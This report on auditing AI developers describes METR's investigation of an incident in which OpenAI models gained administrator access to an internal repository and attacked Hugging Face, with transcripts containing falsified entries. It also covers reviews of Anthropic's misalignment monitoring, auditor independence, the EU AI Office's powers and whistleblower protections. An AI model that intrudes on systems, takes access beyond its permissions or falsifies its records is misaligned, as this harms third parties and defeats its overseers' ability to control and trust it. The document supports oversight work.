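If the auditor pooled all the incidents, they would estimate a total of 117, which is 83 fewer than the actual 200. Estimating publicized and obscure incidents separately gives the right total here, but the estimate for obscure incidents is based on only three matches.

Inside access helps because the auditor can build the second list from a random search of the company's raw records. That list can include misuse whether or not it became public, but it still misses anything absent from the records.

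### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face intrusion from inside the company. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26.

The investigation covered seven agreed questions about the models and their behavior. It did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or how good the company's own investigation and planned fixes were. It therefore did not audit either promise or establish whether OpenAI should have detected the intrusion sooner, but its terms are still a useful precedent.

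In July, METR had published a list of the access that such an investigation would need, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes. At OpenAI it got part of what it wanted:

| Access METR wanted | Access it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the activity |
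| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering most of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behavior were out of scope |

OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from testing how the model would behave in similar situations.

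A more serious criticism is that OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and a company that sets the dates can leave out its most embarrassing weeks. The period excluded related activity since May and a further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. OpenAI replied that a model first gained administrator access to the internal software repository on June 26 and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts supported the end date, but METR had no mandate to check the start date. The dates are reasonable for studying the attack, but an audit of monitoring would have had to start in May, when OpenAI had its first chances to notice the activity.

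The records were also imperfect. For the first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limitations, OpenAI invited it back and provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. METR then drew 100 messages at random from a separate record of the agents' messages and looked for the transcript that produced each one. It concluded that its transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good test for any audit because it checks the company's selection against another source.

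Even so, most transcripts lacked a small part of the activity, and METR estimated that more than 7% contained falsified entries. METR could not rule out that someone or something had altered the record of messages before OpenAI copied it on July 20, but thought this unlikely. Storing daily digital fingerprints of the record outside OpenAI's systems would have made it possible to detect later changes, but not entries that were false from the start.

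The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although that model had taken part in the incident. One of these AI analysts missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. It allowed METR to publish 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

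METR also acknowledged that it wanted companies to keep inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its findings. Compulsory audits would reduce this pressure, because a company could not respond to criticism by refusing the next one.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has worked with Anthropic under several sets of terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based entirely on the internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither.

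The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to see a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

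The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and after seeing them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders cannot tell how much weaker without those examples. The finding does not cover the filters for customers, but it is a reason to be careful about judging any monitoring system from what its owner publishes.

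Anthropic announced broader access on October 15. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) says the arrangement raises questions about independent oversight. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

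An evaluator may be free to publish its conclusions but not the evidence for them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. An audit of misuse monitoring should need fewer such redactions, because counts of unreviewed alerts and late notifications reveal little about how to build a better model.

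### Who qualifies, and who pays

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators who would verify its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. In accounting, having lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be a conflict of interest.

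The comparison with banks is weak because, as Gyges notes, a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. But METR has been willing to publish unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Reviews like this are good evidence of candor, but they do not give METR the power to demand files.

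The reported terms of the Accord call for an "independent" auditor but do not define independence, set qualifications or establish who pays. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 settled similar questions for companies listed on American stock exchanges after a series of accounting scandals. A committee of independent directors hires and oversees the auditor, the lead partner must rotate off after five years, and the auditor may not sell the company certain other services. A separate oversight board inspects the auditors. The Accord already gives each company a board committee that could hire the auditor, but it has no equivalent of the oversight board.

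Few organizations have all the skills these checks require. Accounting firms know how to sample records and test controls, but may not recognize when a model has given dangerous help with a virus. Groups like METR understand the models but have less experience auditing a large company's procedures. A joint team is probably the most practical answer, with rules on its members' shareholdings, recent employment and personal relationships.

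Payment can also affect what an auditor reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the result does not isolate the effect of who paid.

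AI developers could likewise pay into a fund, and a public body could assign auditors and pay them from it. METR relies on donations instead of fees, which removes one conflict of interest but makes it harder to hire enough people to audit six companies every year.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can check a provider without the provider's consent. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider of general-purpose models to hand over documents and information. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model when that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks the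 same fines as one that fails to report a serious incident.

The office could use these powers to carry out much of the six-step audit by letter. It could ask for an index of every closed incident file from January to June, then draw a sample and apply the definition of a serious incident itself. If it instead asked for all serious incidents, the company would apply its own reading of the definition and might send nothing. The office's 2026 requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered monitoring, but the Commission has not published their wording.

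These articles do not let the Commission make surprise inspections of a developer's premises, as it can in competition cases. Access to a model does not show how staff handled an alert, so the office would have to rely on documents and written answers. The Act's exemption for research before a model reaches the market could also give a company grounds to contest some requests. If nobody at the company kept a record, officials would need an employee to tell them what happened.

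### Employees who speak up

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing "covered employees" who raise concerns. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

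The California Legislature also limited this protection to disclosures made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, one of the employee's managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. SB 53 would strongly protect an employee who told the attorney general that the company had hidden a reportable theft of model weights, but it probably would not protect a reviewer who called Canadian police about one violent user. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report violations of law to public bodies.

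Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it receives monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, the company must share the reports with its officers and directors, except that anyone accused in a report must not receive that report. People who report anonymously may still be identifiable if only a few people knew about the incident.

If an employee sues, they must first show that their protected disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway. Courts can order a temporary halt to retaliation and make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees. From January 2027, the attorney general must send lawmakers an annual summary of employees' reports, with no names included.

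A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain staff members' position can be. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

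Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict what employees share, since a conversation with an evaluator could expose a customer's data or an unfixed security flaw. But the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, employees will give the next auditor more guarded answers, whatever the reason for the firings.

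A company and its auditor can reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before the first interview, which subjects staff may discuss and which documents they may show. The agreement should promise that nobody will be punished for answering within those limits, and name someone outside the employee's chain of command who can quickly settle doubtful cases.
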